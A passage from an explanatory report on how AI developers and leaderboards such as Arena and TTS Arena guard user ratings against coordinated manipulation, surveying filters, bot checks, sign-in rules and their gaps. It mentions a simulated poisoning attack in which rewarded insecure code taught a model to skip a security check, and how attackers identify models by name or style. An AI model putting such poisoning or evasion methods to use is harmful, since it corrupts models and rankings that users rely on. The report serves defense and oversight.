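That last requirement conflicts with privacy. Google and Anthropic separate feedback from the user's identity, which protects people who rate sensitive conversations. A developer could apply the cap first and remove the identities afterward. But if the developer discovered a campaign a year later, it could no longer find all the ratings from the accounts involved and train a new model without them. A random label for each account would solve this, but it would also link all of one person's rated conversations.

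Checking feedback against other signals works best when there is a right answer. In the simulated attack by Hillel and colleagues, users rewarded code that skipped a security check, and an automated scan could catch that no matter how many people liked the code. A company can likewise check whether a customer-service chatbot really changed a booking. It's much harder to check an answer about a disputed election or a question of taste. The company could ask paid reviewers, whose judgments trained a better reward model for BlenderBot 3 than a larger number of public ratings did. But then the reviewers' opinions replace the public's, and people who honestly disagree with the reviewers lose their influence along with the trolls. The filters that Meta's researchers tested on simulated trolls also removed some correct labels.

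Finally, a company can test a new model before releasing it, and could use the ratings to choose the tests so that it is less likely to miss a change on an obscure subject. If a topic suddenly attracts many ratings, staff could ask the old and new models the same questions about it and read the answers that changed. This would take some staff time but wouldn't require the company to decide which raters were honest.

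### Protections in use in 2026

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) now explicitly forbids "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes," as well as paying or accepting payment for votes. It also bans automated access and limits each person to one account. Arena can remove people who break these rules or take legal action against them. But in its FAQ, Arena invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like, so an honest user who votes often can't tell from the two pages how many votes would be "excessive."

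Rules alone won't stop an anonymous attacker, so the technical protections matter more. Arena and its developers have described these:

| Protection | What Arena or its developers have said |
|---|---|
| Bot checks | Chatbot Arena used Cloudflare's bot protection by January 2025 and was adding Google's reCAPTCHA |
| Sign-in | Chatbot Arena was adding a login in January 2025 |
| Usage limits | Limits for each model and for all chats together, as of March 2026 |
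| Repeated prompts | Since July 2025, Arena has kept only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes |
| Attempts to learn a model's name | Arena removes these conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes |
| Unusual voters | Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns |

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* is the source for the information about bot checks and sign-in. It is unclear whether people now have to sign in before they vote, because the terms say only that some features may require an account. Arena (2026) says on its help page that usage limits exist partly to prevent abuse and automated use, but doesn't give the numbers an outsider would need to include those limits in the cost formula.

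Filtering out attempts to learn a model's name blocks an attacker's easiest way to identify a model. When asked "Who are you?", several models gave their name or their developer's name more than 90% of the time. The filter has little effect on an attacker who recognizes models by their style, since that attacker can use ordinary prompts.

The filter for unusual voters is the defense most relevant to organized campaigns, but Arena has said the least about it. Arena says it removes people whose votes are "arbitrary, rather than based on the quality of the responses." That describes careless clicking better than a campaign, though the same filter may catch both. Arena gave no figure for how many votes it removes.

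In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently to all votes and reported that the rankings barely changed. This is weak evidence that no large campaign the filters can recognize had distorted the rankings. A careful attacker's votes would have stayed in the data both before and after the change.

Arena's current model evaluation policy doesn't list any measures against vote rigging. The 2025 research paper refers readers to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* for some of the protections, but the company has since marked that page as out of date. Readers now have to piece together how Arena protects its votes from the terms, help pages and changelog.

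TTS Arena is stricter and says more about its methods. Voters have to sign in through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, with an account at least 30 days old. This makes it hard to create many accounts for a sudden campaign, but also keeps out honest newcomers. The site scores each vote for risk using its timing, the voting pattern, and information about the device and network. It records high-risk votes but leaves them out of the ranking without telling the voter. Attackers may therefore keep casting votes that don't count, but honest people whose votes are wrongly excluded won't know to complain.

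Chatbot companies disclose much less about how they protect ratings. OpenAI's *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* says the company uses the puzzles to reduce bot activity and spam, and warns that people who use a VPN, which hides their location, may see them more often. The puzzles make it harder to run many automated accounts, but the page doesn't mention ratings. Google requires people to sign in before rating a Gemini answer, which has a similar effect.

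Even if the companies keep any checks for coordinated ratings secret, they could safely publish some totals. Arena disclosed that its filter for repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes, which doesn't help an attacker get past the filter. OpenAI could report how many ratings it discards each year as suspected manipulation, and how often reviewers later decide that a discarded rating was honest. The second number would matter most to users with unusual opinions, who otherwise can't find out whether their ratings count.
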